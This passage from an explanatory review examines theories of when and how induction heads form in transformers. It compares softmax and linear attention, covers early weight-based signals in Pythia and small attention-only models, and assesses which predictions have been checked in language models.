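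With softmax attention, the best pattern is either nearly even attention or attention concentrated on the previous token. Concentrating attention requires larger weights, which the theory penalizes in proportion to the square of the raw score advantage. The attention-weight formula implies that a small advantage hardly changes where the head attends, so the penalty can outweigh the benefit even when a large advantage would be worthwhile. Intermediate patterns are worse than either extreme, so the best pattern jumps from nearly even to concentrated attention once there are enough examples.

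Linear attention has no softmax, so it can strengthen a pattern gradually. As the number of examples grows, the best solution first changes continuously to uniform attention over all tokens. The head's attention then shifts smoothly towards the previous token.

This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues, who found abrupt drops with linear attention. However, the two results involve different tasks and different horizontal axes. The Bayesian theory compares the final states of separate models trained on different amounts of data, while Zhang and colleagues follow one model through training. A model can stay near its initialization for a long time and then improve quickly, even if a few more examples would have changed its final state only slightly.

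The paper concludes that the jump with softmax attention is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities", because nothing changes beforehand. This claim applies to predictions based only on models trained on smaller datasets. But the theory predicts roughly where the jump will come, at a number of examples that grows with the sequence length *n* as $n\ln^2 n$. And within a single run of the two-weight model, the weights can change long before the loss does.

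### Which predictions researchers have checked in language models

The best-supported prediction is that some internal measures change before the model's behaviour does. Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only model with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text. Between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to write to and read from the same directions in the model's internal state. This change, measured from the weights, came before any measurable sign of the circuit in the model's outputs or attention patterns. Prefix-matching scores and the in-context learning score rose only between steps 8,500 and 17,000.

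Xu found an early signal in larger models using the participation ratio. This ratio is close to 1 if a head's outputs on different test prompts all lie along one line, and higher if they spread over many directions. For the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, it rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion training tokens. The head's induction selectivity rose later, between the checkpoints at 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, so it took at least twice as many tokens to rise, and perhaps nearly twelve times as many.

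Neither measure is a direct counterpart of ln *w*. The participation ratio fell from 27 to 13 and then rose to 48, while the two-weight model predicts a steady rise. The ratio also rises in heads that specialize in other things, so it can show that a head is changing but not that it will become an induction head.

The predicted order of the parts has weaker support. In the model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, attention to the previous token in the first layer began to rise before prefix matching in the second layer. The solvable models seem to predict the reverse order, but they predict when trained parameters grow, while the experiment measured attention. In Reddy's formula, the second layer's attention depends on the product $y = \alpha q$, so even a large α produces little prefix matching until the first layer works. Attention scores alone therefore can't show which parameter grew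 first.

Attention to the previous token also helps predict ordinary text in other ways. Hoogland and colleagues' model learned common three- and four-token sequences before it formed induction heads, and previous-token heads may have helped with that. Previous-token attention doesn't have this added benefit in the artificial tasks, so a first layer that develops early in a language model doesn't refute the theory for the tasks it covers.

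Another result fits the theory less well. In models like the one with several drops, each transition makes the learned solution more complex. Hoogland and colleagues estimated complexity from how freely the weights can change near their current values without raising the loss. This estimate fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while the previous-token heads were forming. They say current theories of stagewise learning don't account for such a simplification.

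Context length has the opposite effect in language models. The onset formula of Aoyama and colleagues implies that making the context four times as long divides the number of updates before onset by about 2.4, whereas the *N*² result predicts that it multiplies the number by 16. This comparison isn't a fair test of the proof, which assumes one prediction per prompt and exactly one relevant pair. In ordinary text, a longer context also brings more predictions and repeated pairs per update. To isolate the effect of having more positions to search, an experiment would have to lengthen the context while keeping the number of useful repeats and trained predictions per update the same.

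In the two-weight table, the thresholded score moves after the continuous measures. Recall accuracy showed a similar lag in the language models that Aoyama and colleagues trained. This match is weak evidence for any particular theory of learning, because a threshold would produce a similar lag on many other training paths.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effects of initial weight size and of separate key and query weights only on their regression task. They suggest that the curves for induction heads in language models look like a mixture of the S-shaped and exponential cases, but they base this on the shape of the plots. A direct test would be to measure the loss on copyable tokens in language models with different initial weight sizes. If the theory also holds for language models, smaller initial weights should lengthen the plateau and leave the transition width almost unchanged.

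The experiments that tested the Bayesian theory used single-layer networks trained to copy random tokens, and some tests used a vocabulary of only five tokens. The measured attention patterns and losses closely matched the predictions. Testing language models the same way would require training many models to completion on different amounts of text, because saved checkpoints from one run can't show how the final model depends on the size of its training set.
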